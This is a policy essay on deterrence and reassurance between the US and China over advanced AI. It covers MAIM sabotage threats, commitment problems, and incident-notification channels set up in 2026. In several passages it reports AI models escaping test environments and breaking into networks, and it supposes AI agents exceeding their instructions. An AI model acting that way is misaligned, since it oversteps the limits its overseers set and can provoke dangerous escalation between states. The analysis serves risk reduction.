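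In Fearon's model, leaders who send either signal never bluff; they always respond if challenged. Tying hands serves leaders better on average but creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made it harder to back down may have to fight. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. Kennedy tied his hands over Cuba and soon regretted it. Obama tied his over Syria, but he did not strike and accepted the criticism that followed.

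An American president could commit to punishing the theft of model weights by publicly promising sanctions or by asking Congress to make them compulsory. *AI Security Priorities* describes the lack of such commitments as a significant gap in American strategy. But the deliberately vague public statement it recommends would bind a president only loosely, since critics would struggle to show that the president had broken it. Harsher responses are even harder to commit to. A government can't easily ask voters to hold it to a promise of covert sabotage, and a public threat to bomb laboratories would probably be illegal.

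An automatic penalty takes the decision away from leaders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese objections. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but a false alarm might then trigger penalties that would be hard to stop.

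Sunk costs are most convincing when they also make the response less damaging to the state making the threat. If China stockpiled chips and moved its developers to Huawei hardware before threatening to end its AI trade with the United States, it would lose less by carrying out the threat. Washington could likewise secure other supplies of rare earths before threatening sanctions. Preparations for sabotage or missile strikes are more dangerous, because a rival that discovers them may think an attack has begun.

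Delaney notes in the IAPS paper that Washington might also mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

Washington could counter Beijing's threat by promising severe retaliation for any attack on American AI, which might make Beijing hesitate and so reduce p. But RAND's Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that retaliating against the attacker's own AI projects would be enough to deter an attack. A state that is behind in the race might welcome an exchange in which both sides lose their projects, because the leader would lose more. Washington would have to threaten something else that Beijing valued, and Beijing might doubt that Washington would escalate that far.

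### Secret weapons and small first steps

A state can parade a missile without making it less effective, but if it shows how it broke into a data centre, the operator will close the gap. Keeping the method secret avoids this but makes the threat less believable. Suppose a state's cyber tools would stop a project nine times in ten, but the rival thinks they would work only three times in ten. If p is 0.9, the rival values going ahead at 55, whereas with an accurate estimate it would value it at 1. It goes ahead, the other state attacks, and a conflict follows that better information and a modest assurance could have prevented.

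Governments can partly solve this problem by letting a rival know they have access to its systems without showing how they got it. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that American military hackers had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. Officials told the newspaper that they had no national security concerns about the report, which suggests they wanted Moscow to know. But even a vague warning prompts the rival to search its systems, and AI tools that find software flaws quickly may make such searches more successful.

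When an attacker hides its identity, the developer it attacks cannot tell which of its activities provoked the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter a state whoever is behind the sabotage. They are right about that risk, but it does not help the developer identify the provocation.

A small early response that its sender acknowledges, at least privately, can be more convincing than a warning. It uses up a secret way into the rival's systems and risks retaliation, and a bluffing government would be less willing to pay that price. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the government is serious. A serious government would take this first step nine times in ten, and a bluffing one only once in ten. After seeing the step, the rival should put the chance at 90 percent:

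(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If serious governments always follow through and bluffing ones never do, p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With q at 0.9, the value of going ahead falls from 45 to 1.

The step is much less informative if it demands so little that a bluffing government would take it too. The step may also reduce q by exposing a weakness that the rival then repairs. And if a government answers every advance with the same minor intrusion, the rival may conclude that it will never do more.

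### Whether halting costs as much as sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja, in their reply, quote a more basic objection to MAIM from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or a rival sabotages the programme, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt.

The model supports this if the rival loses only the project when it is sabotaged and gains nothing by holding back. C and S are then both zero, and the rival goes ahead whenever (1 − pq)G is above zero, which is always true unless the response is certain to come and certain to work.

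In practice, neither C nor S is likely to be zero. An attack could ruin equipment, disrupt trade or start a wider conflict, while a state that gave up one kind of research could keep the rest of its AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that rivals choose safer ones.

Suppose research led by people would bring the rival a gain of 40, with a 10 percent chance of provoking a response and a 90 percent chance that the response would stop it. With C still at 20, this slower research is worth about 34. A recursion would bring a gain of 100, but with p and q both at 0.75, it is worth only about 29. The rival therefore chooses the slower research, although the same threat would not have persuaded it to give up AI altogether.

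This works only if the threatening state can distinguish the two methods and leaves the safer one alone. If both faced the strong threat, with p and q at 0.9, the slower research would be worth about −10 and the recursion 1. An indiscriminate threat would therefore push the rival towards the more dangerous method, which offers a larger prize for the same risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats are useful even against a rival that races regardless, because they force it to spend money on protection instead of research. That would slow the race without stopping it, and the protection would reduce q. Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack. RAND's objection is therefore strong against a demand to give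 up advanced AI, but much weaker against a demand to avoid one method that outsiders can recognise.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

To raise S, a state has to convince its rival that holding back will be safe. This is especially hard for a state that may soon gain decisive superiority. It can promise not to use its new power against others, but they may be unable to enforce the promise once it has that power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

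Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to threaten another country's survival even if powerful AI made that easy. They describe two reasons to doubt such a promise. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a government with superintelligence and a vastly bigger economy. American intentions might also change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance changes current leaders' aims.

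They use a formal version of Fearon's argument to test possible commitments. An aggressive government would gain V from dominating its rival and lose m by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If dominance is worth 100 and breaking the promise loses it 30, the government will wait until it is strong enough to dominate its rival, then break its word. Tying hands is therefore unlikely to work alone. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

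Sunk costs are even less useful for making a promise of restraint believable. Paying for preparations can show a willingness to fight, because a government that does not intend to fight has less reason to pay for them. But a government planning to dominate its rival has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack, so it would pay for the same reassuring gestures and the rival would learn nothing from them.

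An assurance is more likely to prevent an attack when the rival is unsure whether it would be dominated. Suppose Chinese leaders value the harm of a preventive war at 30 and the harm of American domination at 100. They should then attack only if they think the chance of domination is above 30 percent. Suppose they also see a 70 percent chance that superintelligence can bring decisive superiority, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then be the only country to get it, and a 70 percent chance that Washington would then use it against them. The combined chance is about 34 percent, so they attack. If an assurance lowers the last figure to 55 percent, the combined chance falls to about 27 percent and they wait.

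In this example, the assurance prevents a war even though Chinese leaders still think Washington would probably abuse its power. The assurance may need to last only until China catches up. But rapid American progress could raise the other two figures and cancel the benefit, so Washington might have to strengthen its assurances as its AI improved.

### Shared benefits

Both governments might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The average outcome is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

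The argument can also work when one side is ahead. Suppose each country values a share of the future by its square root, so each additional gain matters less. Suppose also that racing gives the United States an 80 percent chance of winning everything and China a 20 percent chance. Racing is then worth 0.8 × √100 = 8 to the United States, the same as a guaranteed 64 percent, and 0.2 × √100 = 2 to China, the same as a guaranteed 4 percent. Any division that gives the United States more than 64 percent and China more than 4 percent would leave both better off than racing.

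A promise to share is hard to enforce because the winner no longer has a reason to keep it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if Washington kept its promise. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far from current policy. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominating its rivals, and a government powerful enough to dominate China might also be able to take them back by force.

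### Limits built into AI

Another proposal is to make AI systems refuse to help their owners dominate other countries. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. Delaney suggests that American specifications could forbid models from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block the creation of new models that lack this safeguard.

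Existing training methods cannot guarantee that a model will follow its specification, and anyone with access to the weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Beijing would have to check every powerful American model it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones. It would have little reason to trust American developers' assurances after the break-ins of 2026, when those developers failed to keep their models inside test environments.

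Dual-use research creates a further gap, because a model that refuses to design weapons might still invent materials or sensors that engineers later use in them. A ban broad enough to cover such inventions would also block much useful science. Making the limits permanent would also be dangerous, because developers might be unable to correct a model whose goals turned out to be harmful.

Engineers could instead design the chips to enforce agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares this approach with agreements that rely on verification alone. Enforcement by the chips makes it harder for a state to abandon an agreement suddenly. But if one state secretly found a way around the rules, its rival might need longer to free its own chips and would fall behind in the meantime. Patell and Guest report that the technology could take several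 years to develop, so it would not help in a crisis before then.

Changes to government are more practical but weaker. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to attack, which would make breaking a promise more politically damaging. Patell and Guest show how easily such a law could fail to cover an AI-enabled first strike. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner and involve few people in combat.

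### Mutual vulnerability

A state may not need to trust its rival's promises if it can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this works in a nuclear standoff. A first strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the initial cost. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,020 when the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, and 9,100 when it has a 10 percent chance. The paper argues that AGI removes this protection, because the winner would dominate every field and the loser could not strike back.

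James Fearon disputes this in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need thousands of components to work together in an operation it could never realistically test. The defender could respond to better missile defences with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons smuggled into the attacker's country. Fearon concludes that even a state with AGI and a much larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and would have limited power to coerce it over vital interests.

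If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons give it a better assurance than any American promise, because it would still have them if Washington changed its mind. His argument is persuasive for AI systems that depend on ordinary factories, sensors and armed forces. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence whose abilities nobody can describe. Chinese leaders might attack out of fear of such a system, even if their weapons would have survived it. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do.

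A state could also leave its AI facilities exposed so that rivals could disable them if it broke its promises. Mueller doubts that this would be easy in the United States, where private companies own many separate sites. Frelinger and Mueller favour making the AI industry resilient instead. Resilience discourages attacks by lowering their chance of success, but exposure gives a rival more control over what happens next, so a government has to choose between them at each site. A government can protect its AI facilities and still leave its rival's nuclear deterrent intact, so nuclear vulnerability is the more practical basis for reassurance.

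Mazarr recommends formal pledges against preemption, which would reassure the leading state in return. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges alone to be enough, and would also have them show restraint in using new AI capabilities and cooperate against AI-assisted biological terrorism.

### How likely China is to hold the United States back

Delaney estimates in the IAPS paper that Chinese attacks would have about a 25 percent chance of holding the United States back. This estimate combines these problems of credibility, and the table gives the main reasons behind the three judgements that produce it.

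| Judgement | Chance | Reasons to expect it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would expect near-total disempowerment | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and Chinese spies would probably notice | Nuclear deterrence may survive, and many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence |
| China would then attack and cause a delay of at least six months | 60% | Beijing would take great risks to protect its sovereignty | Beijing fears escalation, may expect to catch up, and has no clear red line to enforce |
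| The United States would then back down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China would probably accept limits too | Hawks may prevail, protected projects may continue, or Washington may think Beijing is bluffing |

Delaney treats the three judgements as largely independent. Multiplying them does not require independence if each figure assumes that the previous events have happened, as it does in Delaney's wording, but this assumption is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Delaney also points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American retaliation, which links the second judgement to the third.

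An example shows how much this link could matter. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or stubborn. A cautious government backs down 90 percent of the time and a stubborn one 30 percent, which averages 60 percent. China can partly tell them apart, so it attacks a cautious government 80 percent of the time and a stubborn one 40 percent, which also averages 60 percent. The United States then backs down in 70 percent of the cases in which China attacks, and the overall chance rises from 25 to 29 percent. If attacks instead made Americans more stubborn and only 40 percent of governments backed down, the overall chance would fall to 17 percent.

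The estimate also leaves out the cases in which deterrence works best. If the United States expected that China would attack and that it would then back down itself, it might never race, and China would not need to attack. Delaney recognises this possibility, but the second figure counts only delays caused by attacks. The 25 percent therefore estimates how often sabotage would succeed, and the chance that the threat restrains the United States could be higher.

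### When companies make the decisions

Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that private companies make many of the important choices about AI. A company deciding whether to automate its research does not weigh the same losses as its government. Under the strong threat described earlier, a response would make the country lose 20 in addition to the project. Suppose the company would receive the whole gain of 100 but bear only 2 of that additional loss, because the rest falls on other businesses and the armed forces. Going ahead is then worth about 17 to the company, compared with 1 to the country. An assurance worth 10 would persuade the government, but not the company, to hold back.

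The government would have to make up the difference with a fine, a licence condition or the loss of public contracts worth more than about 7. It might not do so in time, particularly if it depended on the company for military technology.

Foreign governments may not take this into account. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a defence contract worth up to $200 million, which strengthens that impression. Beijing could therefore read a commercial decision to automate research as an American bid for dominance. However, Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might also doubt Washington's ability to control AGI that a private laboratory had built.

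Companies can also undermine their government's assurances. Mueller points out that they have strong incentives to attract investors by describing AGI as transformative, and their statements reach a wider audience than the government's. An official promise that American AI poses no threat to China will sound less convincing if the companies building it are promising investors a decisive advantage.

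Threats aimed at a government therefore need to give it a reason and a means to restrain its companies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, argue that companies have often joined restrictive arrangements when membership brought higher prices from governments, access to profitable markets or help with the cost of compliance. Washington could offer these benefits to developers that limited automated research and let outsiders check the limits. The developers would then have their own reasons for restraint, and Beijing would have evidence of it that did not depend on an American president's word.

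## Warning channels and incident talks between governments

Threats and assurances can influence a rival only if they reach it, and some are better delivered in private. Suppose Washington announced publicly that it would sabotage any fully automated AI research in China. Chinese leaders who then limited such research would seem to have given in, and the American president would find it harder to back down. In a private conversation, Beijing could ask exactly what the threshold covered, and either side could adjust its position more easily. But a private threat is somewhat less credible, since few people would know if Washington failed to carry it out.

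A government also needs a way to report an accident before the victim mistakes it for an attack. The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 showed how easily that mistake could happen. If one side responds to an act, it needs to tell the other how far its response will go.

After an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the United States sent Iran a message within hours through the Swiss embassy, urging it not to escalate. A few days later, Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops, killing nobody. The two governments stopped there, and their messages probably helped. But that same night, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. The crew had only seconds to decide, too little time for diplomatic messages between the capitals to help.

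### The official record from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement covers the final decision but not the AI systems that might inform it, such as those that warn of incoming missiles. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the agreement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

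Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Observers had expected the leaders to discuss AI safety, among other subjects, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that, according to the Chinese account, both sides should also make better use of their communication channels, including military ones. Pete Hegseth became the first American defence secretary to accompany a president to China, but he does not appear to have met separately with his Chinese counterpart.

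The more specific commitments grew out of trade talks in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue was held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Trump and Xi then endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington.

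The White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
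| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts agree on nearly everything except the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. The difference should not matter much in practice, since the American government uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. It matters more that neither text defines an incident, because a faulty chatbot and an AI system loose in a military network could both qualify.

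Beijing's account of the leaders' meeting attached more to the agreement, including the statement that "AI must be kept under human control" and a call to prevent misuse. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Two days later, according to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Trump, by contrast, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

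### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

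The leaders met on 19 November, but it is unconfirmed whether the Dialogue held its promised exchange that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a session of the Dialogue nor the incident channel. The list of the trip's achievements that Bessent gave the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not describe a session either. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods.

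Bessent did report one result, an agreement between the leaders that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If so, they went well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he also said the commitment applied to "major" military actions and operations. Using a drone that chose its own target in a skirmish might violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

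The Chinese account of the meeting differs again. Xinhua reported that Xi proposed that the two countries communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It did not describe this as a joint decision or mention military operations. The two accounts are compatible, but an American official who accused China of breaking the agreement could not cite Xinhua's report as proof that Beijing had made it.

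Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the same summit, he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration.

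### Confidence-building and arms control

The American scholar Erica Lonergan thinks such agreements make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) defines these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and make them more transparent to each other, in the hope of preventing accidental escalation. The September agreement fits this category, since it does not limit what either country may build, change the balance of power between them, or provide for verification or enforcement.

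An arms control agreement might cap the size of training runs and provide for inspections of data centres. Each government would then give up some capability and need proof that the other had done the same. An incident channel does not require either government to give up capability, so rivals who distrust each other can agree to it quickly. But because it leaves their capabilities intact, it would do nothing to stop an intelligence recursion.

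Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer precedent for the new channel than the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow that press reports compared it to, because the agreement dealt with dangerous encounters that nobody in either capital had necessarily ordered. American and Soviet ships had shadowed and harassed each other for years before the agreement. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

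The agreement required the two navies to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They were also normally to give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not reduce either fleet. It was more formal than Lonergan's definition suggests because it created obligations, though neither side could enforce them.

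The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked fairly well. Dangerous encounters became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s probably contributed. When war in the Middle East brought about 150 American and Soviet warships into the Mediterranean in October 1973, the fleets avoided a serious clash. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Officers on both sides wanted to avoid collisions, and they did most of their work without publicity.

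The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which neither navy wanted to discuss. It also could not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea on purpose because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage through Soviet waters.

Several conditions that helped the two navies are missing for AI. Both crews could see a near-collision, and often filmed it, whereas the victim and the developer may both fail to notice an AI intrusion. A navy can give orders to its captains, but Washington learns about an escaped system only if a company tells it. Sailors already had international rules for avoiding collisions, but AI developers have no equivalent. The two governments would probably be as unwilling to discuss their secret cyber tools as the navies were to discuss submarines.

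China's record is another reason for caution. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended several military dialogues, including talks on safety at sea, and they resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The Soviet navy kept its annual meetings going through worse disputes. The AI dialogue may be especially fragile because it grew out of trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

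The 1972 agreement's use of advance notice would transfer easily to AI. Governments could tell each other about hazardous tests beforehand, including the network addresses from which AI agents will practise attacks. A country that saw an intrusion from one of those addresses would know whom to call. The list would be useful even if the developer believed that its tests had no internet connection. A state could abuse the list by launching a real attack from a listed address, but that would lead investigators to it.

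### Minutes to decide

In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for handling much more dangerous incidents. Both are members of a US-China expert dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019 and that helps inform official talks. AsiaOne reported their proposals a week before the Washington summit.

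One fear is that an AI system might interfere with another country's nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation against it, leaving that country's government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell any of these from an action the other government had ordered. In another scenario, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. This could happen without anyone making a serious mistake.

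Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang asks for several safeguards:

- a red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons
- a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems
- protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare
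- a shared definition of "meaningful human control"
- a military hotline for AI incidents

The shared definition may be the most valuable of these, because the wording from Shenzhen was loose. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Without a definition, both governments could repeat the same phrase while giving their machines very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but Chinese officials share some of the underlying worry. Beijing warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said much the same at a UN meeting in June 2026.

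A more basic problem with the hotline is that Beijing may not answer in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the usefulness of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. If Beijing needed two days and an American commander had only 20 minutes, the answer would come too late.

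The two governments could help close that gap by authorising their duty officers in advance to send a first message without waiting for political approval, even if it only confirmed that they were investigating. Adding more telephones would not close it. They would also need Sisson's rule, or something like it, to slow the exchange down, because a hotline cannot help people decide whether to retaliate if software has already done so.

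Washington also has trouble deciding who should answer a warning. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its Department of Arms Control, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The American government divides AI between the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and its most prominent negotiator is the Treasury Secretary. A Chinese officer with an urgent warning should already know which of them to call.

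### What an incident notice would say

The governments have not published a format for their notices. A first one could be brief, as in this invented example:

> An AI agent operated by a private company in our country entered three servers of your health ministry between 02:10 and 03:40 UTC today. No government agency ordered this. The agent read file names and may have copied records. The company shut it down at 03:55, and we are checking for other copies of the agent. We are investigating the cause. Our duty officer has authority to answer questions and will send an update at 08:00.

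Each part would help the recipient decide how to respond, and each could be awkward for the sender.

| Part of the notice | What the recipient learns | Why the sender might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| System and operator | Whose model it was, and whether an agency was using it | Washington may want to hide an unreleased model; Beijing may want to hide a company's military work |
| Times | Which records to search | A long delay before discovery exposes poor monitoring |
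| What it touched | Which machines to isolate and which data to check | The details may reveal a software flaw that the sender's own spies use |
| Containment | Whether the danger is over | "Not yet" is an admission that the developer has lost control |
| Person in charge | Whom to call, and whether that person can act | Washington has several candidates; a junior Chinese officer may lack permission to speak |
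| Cause so far | Whether the act was accidental, unauthorised or still unexplained | An early admission may invite demands for compensation |

Beijing would find it particularly sensitive to admit that it had lost control of an AI system. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to international security. American companies would worry more about lawsuits and about competitors learning what their unreleased models can do. The government receiving a warning also has secrets to protect, since its questions may reveal which of its networks it monitors well.

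Governments need to accept "under investigation" as an answer about the cause of an incident, because an early explanation can prove wrong, as Anthropic's did. It is better to send the times and addresses quickly and explain the cause later.

A notice is not proof of innocence, because a state that had ordered an attack could send one too. Suppose the victim's leaders initially think there is a 40 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. They believe that a government whose system had escaped would warn them in time in 80 percent of cases, while one that had ordered an attack would send a false warning in 20 percent. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate then becomes:

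- if a notice arrives: (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 14 percent
- if no notice arrives: (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73 percent

The channel makes silence look much more suspicious, which is dangerous if developers often fail to notice an escape, as happened repeatedly in 2026. If an innocent government would actually manage to send a warning in only 20 percent of cases, the victim can learn nothing from silence, and the chance should stay at 40 percent. Leaders who overestimated the other side's monitoring might retaliate for an accident that nobody in the other country had discovered. To avoid this, the victim should be able to use the channel to ask about an intrusion without waiting for a notice.

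The notice is more convincing when it includes facts that the victim can check and an attacker would not want to reveal, such as the stolen passwords or the address of the agent's control server.

The governments also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Duty officers would soon stop reading the notices if the governments reported every unauthorised connection, but a warning sent only after deaths or ruined equipment would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. A workable rule would require a notice whenever an AI system enters the other country's government, military or critical infrastructure networks without permission, whether or not it does any damage. The rule would need an exception for espionage, which neither government is going to report. That exception is a weakness, but the rule would still cover accidents, which the channel is meant to handle.

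### Declared policy

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly declared an AI-specific threshold along with how it would respond to a crossing. The published results of the September and November summits include no such declaration, and the leaders' statements on human control specify no penalty for a breach. The incident channel is a way to report trouble. Public statements do not explain who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

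Neither government has publicly said it would respond with sabotage or force to an intelligence recursion, a bid for superintelligence or a particular amount of computing power. American policy on attacks against nuclear command systems comes closest to such a statement, but it applies whether or not the attacker uses AI, and it does not specify the response.

The Chinese and American governments may have exchanged warnings in private, but their planners can find very little public evidence of the readiness to attack that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes.

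Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are unlikely to agree there on thresholds for unacceptable provocations, but they could agree on what counts as a reportable incident and name an office in each government to take the other's calls. Neither country would give up any advantage in AI by doing so, and they could test the arrangement with a call the same week.

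## Testing a posture against exercises and alternatives

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly declared an AI-specific threshold and response, so either could still test a posture in private. The test would cover the whole posture: the act officials will not tolerate, the evidence they need, the response they threaten and the assurance they offer.

Suppose American officials are considering a public warning that they will sabotage any fully automated AI research in China. They could give the draft to a team playing the American government and ask China specialists to play Beijing. The Chinese team would see only what Beijing would see, and would decide whether to stop its project. The organisers could replay the crisis without the warning, or with a false alarm, and compare the results. If the Chinese team took the warning for a bluff, or the American team felt obliged to attack a harmless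 project, officials could rewrite the warning before issuing it.

RAND's published exercises on AGI are simpler than this. They confront Americans with a crisis and record how they argue about it.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players receive reports of a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend, then get further news, usually worse, and discuss it again. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Notetakers record which questions the arguments depended on and what the players wished they had ready.

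In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs.

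Players found the Chinese programme more or less threatening depending on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that could make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

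Players often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some considered giving laboratories access to classified data. But they lacked the information to choose a response, because they could not tell whether China's schedule was realistic, whether the American company's claim was true, or how long an advantage would last.

These arguments are a reason not to use AGI as a threshold. The players struggled to judge whether a company in their own country had reached it, even though the company was asking for their help. They would have had far less evidence about a secretive Chinese project. Their disagreement also means that Beijing could not predict the American response from the facts of a crisis alone, because the response would depend heavily on which advisers were present.

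### An attack without a known attacker

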